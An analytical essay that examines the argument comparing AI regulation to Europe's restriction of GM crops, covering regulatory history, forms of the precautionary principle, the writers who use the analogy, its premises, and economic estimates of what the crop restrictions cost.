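# The GM Crop Precedent as an Argument Against AI Regulation

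## How GM crops came to be regulated, and what precaution means

The GM crop precedent is an argument against regulating artificial intelligence (AI), made by analogy with genetically modified (GM) crops. European governments restricted these crops out of caution from the late 1990s on. Proponents say the feared harms never appeared and the restrictions led to losses of food, income and perhaps lives, so governments would repeat the mistake if they held back AI because of uncertain dangers. The argument relies on a regulatory history that proponents often describe as a single ban, and on the precautionary principle, which has several competing definitions.

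A GM crop is one into which scientists have inserted genetic material in the laboratory, often from another species. Two traits dominate. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops, usually called Bt crops, carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Many varieties now have both traits. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large commercial scale in 1996, above all in the United States. They now grow about 200 million hectares of them worldwide, mostly soybean, maize and cotton.

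### Two regulatory paths

In 1986, a decade before that first big season, the Reagan administration issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among three existing agencies under laws already in force. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) assesses whether a plant could become a pest to other plants. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including the insecticide that a Bt plant makes in its own tissue. The Food and Drug Administration is responsible for food, and since 1992 it has relied on formally voluntary consultations. The framework was meant to be product-based, so regulators would respond to what a thing is or does, regardless of how it was made. But for decades the USDA reviewed GM plants mainly when their developers had used DNA from a plant pest, a criterion based on how the plants were made.

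The United States regulated GM crops more lightly than Europe did, but it did regulate them. Purnhagen and Wesseler point out in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle* that American and Canadian regulatory texts never mention the precautionary principle, yet both countries expect developers to meet regulatory requirements before their products reach the market.

The European Community, as the EU then was, instead adopted a special law in 1990, Directive 90/220, which required developers to get official consent before releasing any genetically modified organism into the environment or putting it on sale. This pre-market approval was process-based, meaning that the method used to make a plant determined whether the law applied. Breeders who used radiation or chemicals to mutate a plant's genes needed no such consent. Purnhagen and Wesseler describe today's EU system as a hybrid, in which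 the process determines whether a plant needs authorisation and the authorities then assess the product.

The system approved some crops at first. The Commission, the EU's executive, authorised an insect-resistant maize called MON810 for import and cultivation on 22 April 1998, according to Anses' *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), a review by the French food safety agency. Approvals then stopped, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules. No statute imposed the pause, so people call it a de facto moratorium, and accounts differ on its dates. The United States dated its start to October 1998 in its complaint, while the news agency Agence Europe (2006) dated the pause from 1998 to 2004. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that examined it found a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to USTR's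 *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's case summary. August 2003 is when the WTO established the panel. The Commission did not approve another crop until May 2004, when it authorised a sweet maize for import as food.

The EU rewrote its law during the pause. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive, cited the precautionary principle in its first article, and required whoever held the consent for a crop to keep monitoring it after planting. Regulation 1829/2003 created a central procedure for GM food and feed, in which the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk and the Commission and member states decide whether to authorize the product.

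Meanwhile the United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the moratorium at the WTO. In reports circulated on 29 September 2006, the panel found that a moratorium had existed, which the EU had denied, and that it had caused undue delay in the approval procedures, including those for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed. The panel did not find that the EU's own conduct had broken the trade rules on risk assessment or scientific evidence. But several national governments had banned products that the EU had already approved, and the panel held that none of those bans rested on an adequate risk assessment.

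CAST (2013), a paper by the American Council for Agricultural Science and Technology that openly opposes the precautionary principle, presents the ruling as a rejection of the EU's attempt to rely on that principle. This is fair for the national bans but too strong for the rest of the ruling. At EU level, the panel condemned delays but left pre-market approval in place. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 and agreed with the EU to suspend the arbitration a month later, but USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

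The EU's own courts had also repeatedly struck down French and Italian bans on approved products. Directive 2015/412 then allowed governments to exclude their territory from a crop's authorisation without showing that the crop was dangerous. Nineteen of the then 28 member states did so for MON810, though Belgium excluded only part of its territory.

The last big dispute concerned gene editing, in which breeders change a crop's own genes at chosen points, often leaving no foreign gene in it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with such newer mutation techniques fall under the GM legislation, so a small edit that might have arisen by chance in a field needed the same authorisation as a gene from a bacterium. The EU has since reversed much of this. According to the European Commission, Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It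 entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover all these plants until then. Under the new rules, plants in the first of two categories will count as conventional once the authorities have verified their status. Plants in the second category, which have more complex changes, will still need risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, according to the Commission.

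### What Europe grows and what it buys

Europe did not ban GM food, contrary to a common claim. At the time of the WTO case, CORDIS (2006), the EU's research news service, reported the Commission's reply that safe GM products had never been banned and that more than 30 GM foods and feeds had been approved. The Commission still authorises GM products. On 22 September 2025 it cleared products of another GM maize, the subject of the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP51291* (2025).

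Europe grows hardly any GM crops, and their area is a negligible share of the world total. MON810 maize, now 28 years old, is the only GM crop that EU farmers may plant, and only two countries plant it. Anses gives a total of 70,317 hectares in 2024, up from 48,225 the year before, with 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal. Guerrero's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a USDA report from Madrid, estimates almost 70,000 hectares in Spain for 2025. Portugal's area fell by 37 per cent that year to 575 hectares, less than one per cent of the country's maize, according to *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026), the annual report of its food and veterinary authority, DGAV.

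Factors other than the law also keep the area small. MON810 protects only against corn borers, so it is profitable only where those insects are a serious pest, chiefly the Ebro valley in north-eastern Spain. Guerrero adds that food-grade maize sells for more and that most food manufacturers have dropped GM ingredients, which leaves animal feed as the only outlet. She also calls MON810 obsolete. Still, regulation explains the lack of alternatives, since a Spanish farmer who wanted a newer GM trait could not legally plant one.

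European livestock are fed largely on imported soy. The EU imported about 14 million tonnes of soybeans in the 2025/26 season, with 13.7 million forecast for 2026/27, according to USDA figures relayed by Safras e Mercado's *EU SOYBEAN IMPORTS SEEN AT 13.7M TONS IN 2026/27*. It also imported 8.83 million tonnes of soybean meal between July and 21 December 2025, according to Commission data relayed by Tridge's *The European Union in the 2025/26 marketing year reduced the import* (2025).

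These totals mix GM and conventional soy, so the GM share has to be inferred from the soybeans' origin. The United States and Brazil, where farmers grow GM soybeans almost exclusively, supplied 4.74 million of the 6 million tonnes of soybeans that Tridge reports for the same months. Guerrero gives a direct estimate for Spain, which buys nearly 6 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year. She describes almost all of it as GM and puts non-GM meal at barely 2 per cent of sales.

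The EU often approves a new trait for import later than American farmers start planting it, and a cargo containing an unapproved trait is a legal risk for the importer. Guerrero reports that American maize exports to Spain collapsed after 1998 for this reason, and that Spanish traders turned to Brazil, Ukraine and other EU countries. The exports have since revived, and she expected them to pass 2 million tonnes in 2024/25. Still, European restrictions affected growers and plant breeders far more than feed imports, so anyone who uses the precedent carefully has to talk about lost cultivation and slow approvals instead of a ban on food.

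### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Purnhagen and Wesseler trace the legal idea of precaution to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the 1970s, a principle of foresight in environmental policy. It has since entered dozens of treaties and statutes, in wordings that differ considerably. The differences matter here because opponents tend to attack the most demanding wording and defenders to fall back on the mildest.

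The mildest well-known text is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This weak form of the precautionary principle does not require anyone to forbid anything, and it applies only when the threatened damage is grave and the measure is worth its cost.

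The Wingspread statement came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at a conference centre in Wisconsin. It omits both qualifiers. It says that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. This points towards the strong form, which holds a technology back until it is shown to be safe, though "precautionary measures" could still mean something short of a ban. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature is more direct. It says that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". CAST objects that nobody fully understands the potential effects of any technology, so this wording would prohibit any technology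 it was applied to.

The strong form has a second difficulty, which CAST takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Banning a crop can also do harm, for instance by keeping Golden Rice, a GM rice bred to supply vitamin A, from children who lack the vitamin. A rule against every action that might be dangerous therefore forbids both the crop and the ban. To apply the rule, a regulator has to choose which dangers count, and the principle gives no basis for choosing.

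The European Commission tried to define its own version of precaution in a 2000 communication. Officials should first complete as full a scientific assessment as they can, and apply precaution only when deciding what to do about the risk. Any measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with how they have treated similar cases. They must examine the benefits and drawbacks of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. The communication also allows them to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law similarly permits *provisional* measures while uncertainty persists, pending a fuller assessment. CAST complains, with some justice, that the Commission never specified how much evidence of risk is enough to justify precaution, and left politicians to decide case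 by case.

On paper, the EU holds a fairly weak form of precaution with procedural safeguards, but its GM law works more strictly. Where a product needs authorisation before sale, doubt keeps it off the market by default, and no official has to adopt a measure and defend it as proportionate. The conditions of 2000 don't constrain anyone while an application sits in the queue. This is roughly what happened to the 24 delayed products in the WTO case.

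The two forms call for very different responses to a current question about MON810. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, grows as a weed in Spain. Anses reports that researchers there crossed it with MON810 in experiments and obtained hybrids that make the insecticidal protein and resist the target insects. If this happened in farmers' fields, the gene could establish itself in the weed and could also undermine the refuges, the plots of non-Bt maize that farmers sow so that corn borers do not evolve resistance. Nobody has shown that it causes such damage. Under the weak form, this uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, and the natural response is to survey the teosinte near the fields and test it for the gene, a cheap measure that Anses' experts requested. Under the strong form, Spanish farmers would have to stop planting their 70,000 hectares until the company had shown that the gene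 cannot spread or does no harm if it does.

Under the innovation principle, new technologies are allowed by default and regulated only for specific, demonstrated problems. The principle has no founding text comparable to the Rio Declaration, and in Brussels the phrase often means only that lawmakers must consider how a proposal would affect innovation. In the first sense, which is the one that matters for the AI debate, it would let the planting continue and require no survey until someone had demonstrated damage. The company that holds the MON810 authorisation has taken a position close to this. It regards teosinte as a general problem of maize farming and sees no case for reporting on it as part of the crop's safety assessment. The innovation principle and the weak form of precaution would both allow the planting, but they differ on whether anyone must pay to look for a harm that nobody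 has yet proved.

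## The argument from GM crops to AI, premise by premise

People who cite GM crops against AI rules usually want to show that the precautionary principle does damage. An early and fairly complete version of this argument is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They want governments to follow the innovation principle instead, as they say the United States did with the early internet.

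In a single paragraph on GM crops, they argue that some countries have banned the import or cultivation of GM organisms out of fear, although scientists almost unanimously consider them safe. They list four harms: higher food prices; higher greenhouse gas emissions, because farmers clear forest to make up for the lower yields of non-GM crops; thousands of malnutrition deaths that GM crops could have prevented in African countries that delayed approval; and severely limited incomes for small African farmers because of the bans in many European countries.

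The report then criticises 11 AI policies in three groups. The first group is bans, for instance on autonomous weapons, government use of facial recognition, or delivery robots. The second requires permission first, which Castro and McLaughlin call "Mother may I?" regulation. One example is a computer scientist's proposal for a national board that would audit, monitor and license major algorithms. The third group imposes hurdles that they consider costly and unnecessary. Castro and McLaughlin do accept some rules, such as safety regulation of self-driving cars, but not limits on such cars to protect jobs.

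They are less clear about when a government may act. In one place they accept regulation where markets, courts and existing law will probably not suffice and the harm would be more than minor. A government could conclude this before anyone is harmed. But they also tell policymakers to wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur". A company about to release a dangerous model might face regulation under the first standard but would not under the second.

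### The exception for nuclear power

Castro and McLaughlin concede that precaution makes sense for some technologies, such as nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". A critic can therefore accept everything they say about GM crops and still want precaution for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The critic only has to argue that these models are more like nuclear power than GM crops.

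ITIF rejects that comparison, but nothing about crops supports the rejection. Castro and McLaughlin dismiss Elon Musk's warnings about AI as nonsense and quote two people in support. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher, says a machine takeover has no chance of happening. Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, compares its likelihood to that of someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego. The GM analogy depends on these opinions, which are about AI as it stood in 2019 or earlier.

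Most other opponents of precaution see nuclear power as the leading example of a useful technology that excessive fear held back, not as the exception, and they often cite it alongside GM crops. So even people who agree that precaution has a bad record disagree about which technologies to count as part of it.

### Golden Rice and "frankenfoods"

John Cochrane is an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and an adjunct scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute. He used the GM precedent in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay for the collection *The Digitalist Papers*. He writes that vague fears of "frankenfoods" led Europe to essentially ban GM foods "despite no scientific evidence of harm", and that such bans are spreading to poorer countries, where they block vitamin-A rice. chandsooran quotes the passage at length in the Substack post *Cochrane's Law*.

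GM crops are one item in Cochrane's list of technologies that societies wrongly gave up, along with China's ocean-going fleets in the 1400s, nuclear power, fracking and new embryonic stem cell lines. The list supports his more general argument that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a new technology, so nobody can write good rules for one in advance. Regulators learned how to make aircraft safe by watching aircraft fail, and a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rule book for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Cochrane concludes that governments should deal with AI's problems as they appear. *AI, Society, and Democracy*, a post by one of his Hoover colleagues on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints his conclusion and adds that the colleague is "somewhat more worried".

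Two of his facts about GM crops are wrong. Europe never banned GM food, and it imports a great deal of GM feed. He also says that vitamin-A rice has saved the eyesight of millions. That cannot be right, because no country had approved the rice for commercial planting until the Philippines did so in July 2021. Center for Genetics and Society's *How Biotech Crops Can Crash—and Still Never Fail*, an article from a group critical of such crops, reports that approval. The claim would not help his argument about forgone benefits even if it were true, because that argument needs the rice to have been kept from children who would have eaten it.

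Cochrane made the comparison again in 2026 on *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato podcast. He and his host, Ryan Bourne, criticised a statement by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures who wanted "guardrails" to steer AI. Bourne asked about proposals to make developers of frontier models convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do with drugs. Cochrane objected that nobody had identified a market failure for such a rule to correct, and that governments would use it to censor what chatbots say. He also suspected that AI companies want regulation because it protects them from new competitors. None of these objections depends on GM crops, which he brought up to show that a government can turn off a technology for a generation. He thinks competition between countries usually prevents this danger.

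Cochrane also gives an exception, though he does not present it as one. He believes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the Covid pandemic, which is a contested claim, and concludes that virus research needed regulating while people worried about GM maize. He takes this as proof that the authorities fear the wrong things. But if he is right, they also missed an enormous danger, and waiting for experience was the wrong policy.

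Brussels Signal's *EU's vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (May 2024) uses GM crops to argue against the EU's AI Act. It says that panic led the EU to ban drought-resistant seeds and Golden Rice, and to bully poor countries into rejecting them. The article concedes that the Act is more nuanced, since most AI applications will be in an unregulated category and only high-risk ones need an evaluation before they enter the market. Its main complaint is that AI will not stay in these categories, because a tool for harmless data analysis in one country could become a tool for scoring citizens in another. This criticism of the Act may be fair, but it relies on a difference between AI and crops, since insect-resistant maize does not change its function when someone else plants it.

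Adam Thierer has made the most careful use of the precedent. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute and previously worked at Mercatus, Heritage and Cato, according to the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. All four organisations favour free markets. His 2019 HumanProgress essay, *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle*, discusses Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident and the delay of Golden Rice. Some readers took the essay as a rejection of all preemptive regulation, and Thierer corrected them on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated purpose is to keep politicians from interfering with technology.

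In that post he separates hard precaution, which prohibits, from soft precaution, which requires a permit. He mainly criticizes hard precaution, because a ban ends all experimentation. He finds permits "somewhat easier to justify" and says that large aircraft and medicines obviously deserve extra scrutiny, though slow review can also lead to deaths. He thinks it would be imprudent to ban all new AI because of a Terminator scenario. But he expects some precautionary controls to remain necessary, and suggests that genetic editing may need them.

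Thierer has stated his test for the strictest controls in two ways. In his post on Golden Rice, he says bans are justified when a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible *and* potentially catastrophic. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), which does not discuss GM crops, has nearly the same list but joins it with *or* and adds direct threats to life and limb. A five per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI would not justify a ban under the first wording, because it is not highly probable, but it might under the second. Thierer says autonomous weapons already meet the test and the vast majority of AI does not, so he would keep a permissive default for the rest.

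Other outlets link the two technologies more loosely. Genetic Literacy Project's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2023) complains that "the same crowd" wants to slow both crop biotechnology and AI. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* objects that proposed AI legislation would write the precautionary principle into law, and the magazine lists the article beside one on Nobel laureates who called a campaign against crop biotechnology a "crime against humanity".

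### Who makes the same argument without the crops

Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible with little or no restriction. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. The manifesto explicitly endorses accelerationism and lists the precautionary principle among its enemies, but its example is nuclear power, and it does not mention GM crops. Andreessen claims that the principle was "invented to prevent" large-scale civilian nuclear power. This is historically wrong, because the principle began as a general principle of German environmental policy.

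The manifesto still has the same form as the GM argument. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. The closest he comes to GM crops is a reading list that includes Matt Ridley and Calestous Juma, who have both defended them. In *GM Crops Like Golden Rice Will Save the Lives of Hundreds*, Ridley (2019) argues that EU regulators are required to consider every hazard of a new technology, however implausible, while discounting its benefits and ignoring the dangers of what it would replace. Andreessen's accounting is biased the other way, because it includes deaths that AI could prevent but not deaths that it might cause.

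Of the writers discussed here, only Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist, and he does not cite GM crops. Castro, McLaughlin, Cochrane and Thierer do cite GM crops or Golden Rice, but they argue from free markets and cost-benefit analysis, and all except Cochrane explicitly allow precaution for some catastrophic risks. Quoting them as accelerationists would therefore be unfair.

Brian Williamson, a consultant who advises clients on telecoms and technology policy, comes closer to the argument from GM crops but doesn't use them as an example. *It's time to jettison the precautionary principle*, his guest essay of November 2025 for the newsletter Exponential View, names AI, climate and biotech as fields where Europe is too cautious. Germany got about 61 per cent of its electricity from zero-emission sources in 2024, and he cites an industry analysis that the share could have approached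 94 per cent if the country had kept its nuclear plants. He also describes a Swedish company that has waited 16 years for EU clearance of a ship paint that saves fuel by stopping barnacles. The paint is a close parallel to the GM products that waited for EU approval, because the regulators assess each substance alone and never compare it with the one already in use. Williamson also gives an example that favours caution, in which an American official kept thalidomide off the market by insisting on more data while the drug caused severe birth defects elsewhere.

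MCC Brussels' *How the EU Strangles Innovation* goes further than any of these. MCC Brussels is an offshoot of a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed. The paper's summary concludes that Europe must abandon the precautionary principle entirely. It says the principle has had a particularly severe effect on European farming, but mentions neither GM crops nor AI. It defines precaution as the idea that no effort is too great to ward off a risk, however small. That definition is more extreme than the strong form of the principle and contradicts the EU's own guidelines of 2000, which require proportionate measures.

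Other technologies can take the place of crops in the argument. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, opposes precaution for AI on the ground that American regulators' delay of an ulcer drug led to up to 15,000 deaths. It adds a model in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay of driverless cars causes 15,500 needless deaths. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses railroads, airlines and nuclear power to argue against federal AI rules. Conversely, Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward’s Epistemology* (2026) attacks precaution by citing children who went blind while regulators worried about speculative ecological risks. It objects that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whatever is new and none on what already exists, such as coal plants.

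### The premises

The argument in full has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricting GM crops cost a great deal.
2. The restriction was a mistake that people could have recognised at the time.
3. The proposed AI rules resemble the GM rules.
4. AI resembles GM crops in the respects that matter.
5. So AI rules would be a costly mistake.

None of these writers sets out the argument premise by premise. Most assert the first premise in a sentence or two and leave the others unstated.

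The first premise has to be about the losses the restrictions caused, minus any harm they prevented. These net losses are hard to establish. Deaths in Africa count against European policy only if that policy led African governments to delay GM crops, farmers would otherwise have grown them, and the harvest would have reached the people who died. Some scholars doubt that Europe itself lost much. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes, with disapproval, Norwegian researchers who think that EU law "arguably served European communities well" by restricting the early GM crops.

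Opponents of AI rules leave out the second premise most often, but I think the argument depends heavily on it. If Europe's caution was sensible given what people knew in 1999, and the crops merely turned out to be safe, then the episode shows that false alarms happen and cost money, which supporters of precaution already accept. Similarly, someone who insures a house that never burns down loses the premiums but hasn't made a mistake. AI regulators must decide without hindsight, so the precedent can guide them only if Europe made an error that people could have recognized at the time. The scientific consensus that ITIF cites in 2019 doesn't settle whether it did, because the moratorium began only three years after large-scale planting.

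It is also possible that the restriction was reasonable at first and became a mistake as evidence of safety accumulated. In that case, the GM precedent would be a reason to review AI rules regularly, but not an objection to adopting them.

The third premise is needed because the losses came from particular GM rules. AI proposals range from bans and licences to duties to test a model or report an incident. The rule Bourne described, which bars release until a regulator is satisfied, has the same default as the EU's GM law. A duty to report incidents does not, because the product stays on the market while the company reports. Anyone who calls all of these proposals precautionary and then cites the losses from GM bans has not shown that the proposals work like those bans.

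For the fourth premise, the respects that matter are those that affect how much harm each kind of error would do. They include whether tests before release can find the dangers, how much damage the technology could do, and whether people could recall it if it went wrong. Some differences between AI and crops could strengthen the argument. ITIF describes AI as a general-purpose technology that will affect most of the economy, whereas MON810 maize has the narrow use of killing corn borers. If AI's benefits are that much broader, delay would do more harm than it did with crops, and the case against AI rules would be stronger than the precedent suggests.

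One could use Cochrane's long list to argue without the last two premises. If fears about new technologies nearly always prove false, and GM crops are just one example, then AI need not resemble crops in particular. But showing this would require counting both false and justified alarms, and the list includes only false ones. Williamson's thalidomide case and Cochrane's own engineered virus would both have to be counted as justified.

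### Three conclusions of different strength

"AI rules would be a costly mistake" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support from the GM case.

| Conclusion | 1. High cost | 2. Recognisable mistake | 3. Similar rules | 4. Similar technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Needed | Needed | Needed for every kind of AI rule | Needed for all AI, including frontier models |
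| No approval before release | Needed | Needed | Needed for approval rules only | Needed for the models that would require approval |
| Rules must count their own costs | Needed only in a weak form | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Williamson argues for the first conclusion in an article for CEPA, a policy institute. He writes that governments regulated specific uses of steam and electricity, such as railways, rather than the technologies themselves. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, the answer is a surveillance law that applies with or without AI. GM history partly supports this, since the United States relied on existing agencies and laws. But those agencies still examined many GM crops before sale, so the American example is poor support for letting AI companies face no checks in advance. It also doesn't show that existing laws cover everything a frontier model might do.

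Castro, McLaughlin and Cochrane hold the second conclusion, which allows liability, reporting duties and even compulsory testing, as long as a company does not have to wait for permission. Thierer does not fully share it, given what he says about aircraft and medicines. This conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, because approval before release is worth its delays mainly where a mistake would be very grave or impossible to undo. ITIF excepts nuclear power for this reason. If frontier models belong in the same class as nuclear power, the conclusion fails for them but still holds for spam filters and delivery robots.

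The third conclusion hardly depends on GM crops, since it requires only that restrictions can do serious harm of their own. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) starts from the general point that regulation reduces some risks and brings countervailing harms, just as a technology brings both benefits and risks. The European Commission accepted this in its guidelines of 2000. Supporters of AI rules can agree without giving up any particular rule, but they would have to accept a duty to estimate what people lose for each month that an application waits, which the EU's GM procedure never effectively imposed.

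## What restricting GM crops cost

The first premise depends on economists' attempts to estimate what people lost while GM crops waited for approval or stayed banned. Economists cannot observe harvests that nobody grew, so they measure how GM crops performed where farmers could plant them and estimate how the same crops would have performed elsewhere. The measurements are fairly good, and most of the disagreement is about the estimates for places that never grew the crops.

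### What farmers gained where they could plant

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies that used farm surveys or field trials to compare GM with conventional soybean, maize or cotton. On average, GM crops yielded 22 per cent more, were grown with 37 per cent less pesticide, and earned farmers 68 per cent more profit. Profit here means revenue minus variable costs, including the higher price of GM seed.

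Of the two main traits, insect resistance raised yields by 25 per cent and cut pesticide use by 42 per cent. Herbicide tolerance raised yields by 9 per cent and did not reduce the quantity of pesticide used, though farmers spent 25 per cent less on it because the weedkiller glyphosate is often much cheaper than the products it replaced. The average profit gain from herbicide tolerance was 64 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 25 per cent decrease to a 153 per cent increase.

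Yield gains from GM crops were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones, and profit gains were about 60 points higher. Smallholders in the tropics lose more of their crop to insects, and GM seed is often cheaper there because companies hold no patent on it.

Many of the 147 studies did not report a sample size or a measure of variance, so Klümper and Qaim could not give the more precise studies more weight, as meta-analysts normally do. Articles in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. This may be because journals prefer striking results, but Klümper and Qaim think it more likely that reports by campaign groups and other critics biased the non-journal figures downwards. Their data can't really settle this, because the usual check for publication bias requires the missing variances. They found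 no significant difference between industry-funded studies and the rest.

Brookes (2026), of the consultancy PG Economics, gives the newest global total in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimating that GM crops added $384.9 billion to farm incomes over those years, an average of $106 per hectare. About two thirds of the gain came from higher production and the rest from lower costs. Farmers in developing countries received 52 per cent of the total.

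These are gains from planting GM crops. Multiplying $106 by the number of banned hectares would not reliably measure the losses from bans, because those hectares may have had fewer pests, or more. Farmers who choose a new seed may also be better farmers than their neighbours, in which case part of the measured advantage is not due to the seed.

### What whole countries gained, and what the bans cost

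Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, avoid the problem of better farmers by looking at entire countries. They use data on 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019 and combine three comparisons: before and after approval, countries that did and did not approve a GM crop, and crops with and without GM varieties. If a country's maize yields rise relative to its wheat yields after it approves GM maize, and no such gap opens in countries that ban GM maize, the method attributes the gap to the GM seed. A drought or new farm subsidy that affects all of a country's crops equally does not change the gap.

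Hansen and Wingender argue that governments did not approve GM crops mainly where they expected large gains, which would have made the method misleading. Approving and banning countries had similar climates, incomes and farm productivity before 1996. They differed mainly in how strong public opposition was when the question of approval first came up. Before approval, yields of the crops also followed the same trend in approving countries as elsewhere.

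Ten years after approval, yields of the GM crops had risen by about 40 per cent relative to other crops, and farmers had adopted GM seed on 80 per cent of the area. Most of the effect came from cotton and maize, and it depended heavily on income and climate. The model predicts that maize yields would rise by 64 per cent in a poor, warm country like India, and that only cotton yields would rise in a country like the United States.

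This helps to explain why national data seem to contradict the farm studies. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no significant sign in national data on maize, cotton and soybean that genetic engineering had changed the rate at which yields were rising. That is a problem for the claim that GM crops have simply fed more people. Hansen and Wingender get the same result for American maize and soybean, but they object to applying it to poorer and warmer countries. American farmers already controlled weeds and insects fairly well by other means, and they adopted GM seed because it made pest control cheaper, which does not raise yields.

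The American result is also imprecise. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize made yields in a country like the United States grow 0.7 per cent faster each year, with a standard error of 0.8. That is compatible with no effect and with a gain of more than 20 per cent after ten years. The national data therefore rule out a dramatic jump in American maize yields but not a moderate one.

Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of farm output worldwide in 2019. Without them, farmers would have needed 3.4 per cent more cropland, an area about the size of Spain, to produce the same amount. If every government had lifted its ban on cultivation ten years earlier, output in 2019 would have been worth another $69 billion. Farmers would have grown 28 per cent more maize, 26 per cent more rapeseed, 13 per cent more cotton and 4 per cent more soybean. By this estimate,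 the bans prevented about two thirds of the potential gains from existing GM crops, and sub-Saharan Africa lost the most.

The $69 billion is the best available estimate of what the bans cost, but it is much less certain than the $39 billion. It relies on predictions for countries that never grew the crops, including the one for Indian maize. Only about 2 per cent of the crop and country combinations in the data ever switched to GM, so Hansen and Wingender had to assume that income and frost change the effect in the same way for all four crops. They also in effect assumed that farmers in newly approving countries would take up GM seed as quickly as farmers did in Argentina or the United States. That assumption is optimistic, because many African smallholders have little access to credit or commercial seed.

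Another problem is that they value the extra harvest at existing prices. If the world grew 28 per cent more maize, its price would fall. Consumers would gain, and farmers who did not adopt the new seed would lose. *GM Crops and Trade Policies* (Han, 2026) uses a trade model to study such effects on welfare and spending, including the effects of bans on cultivation and imports.

The $69 billion figure covers every ban in the world, including China's ban on growing GM soybean and India's refusal of GM maize. European restrictions account for only part of it.

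### How to calculate a forgone benefit

Studies of a single delayed crop use a simpler method. For each year, the researcher multiplies the crop's area by the share planted with the new variety and by the gain per hectare. For a crop that improves health, the number of people who eat it and the health gain per person replace the area and the gain per hectare. Adoption normally follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. The researcher discounts each future year's benefit at a rate *r*, because people value benefits more now than later, and adds up the years to get a present value *V*.

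If the crop arrives *T* years late, people still get the whole stream of benefits, but every part of it comes *T* years later. The loss is therefore

*L* = *V* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)).

Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, applied this approach to three crops, including a GM cowpea that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar that destroys much of the harvest in West Africa. For Nigeria they assumed a yield gain of 12.5 per cent, adoption that levels off at 40 per cent after 20 years, and a discount rate of 4 per cent. The present value to producers and consumers together is about $713 million. A delay of one year costs 713 × (1 − 0.961), or $28 million, and a delay of ten years costs 713 × (1 − 0.670), or $235 million.

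The table shows how the losses change with the assumptions. The one-year and ten-year losses at 40 per cent adoption are the paper's results. The other values follow from the formula under the simplifying assumption that benefits rise in proportion to adoption.

| Delay | Adoption levels off at 20% | At 40% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $14 million | $28 million | $56 million |
| 4 years | $53 million | $105 million | $211 million |
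| 10 years | $118 million | $235 million | $470 million |

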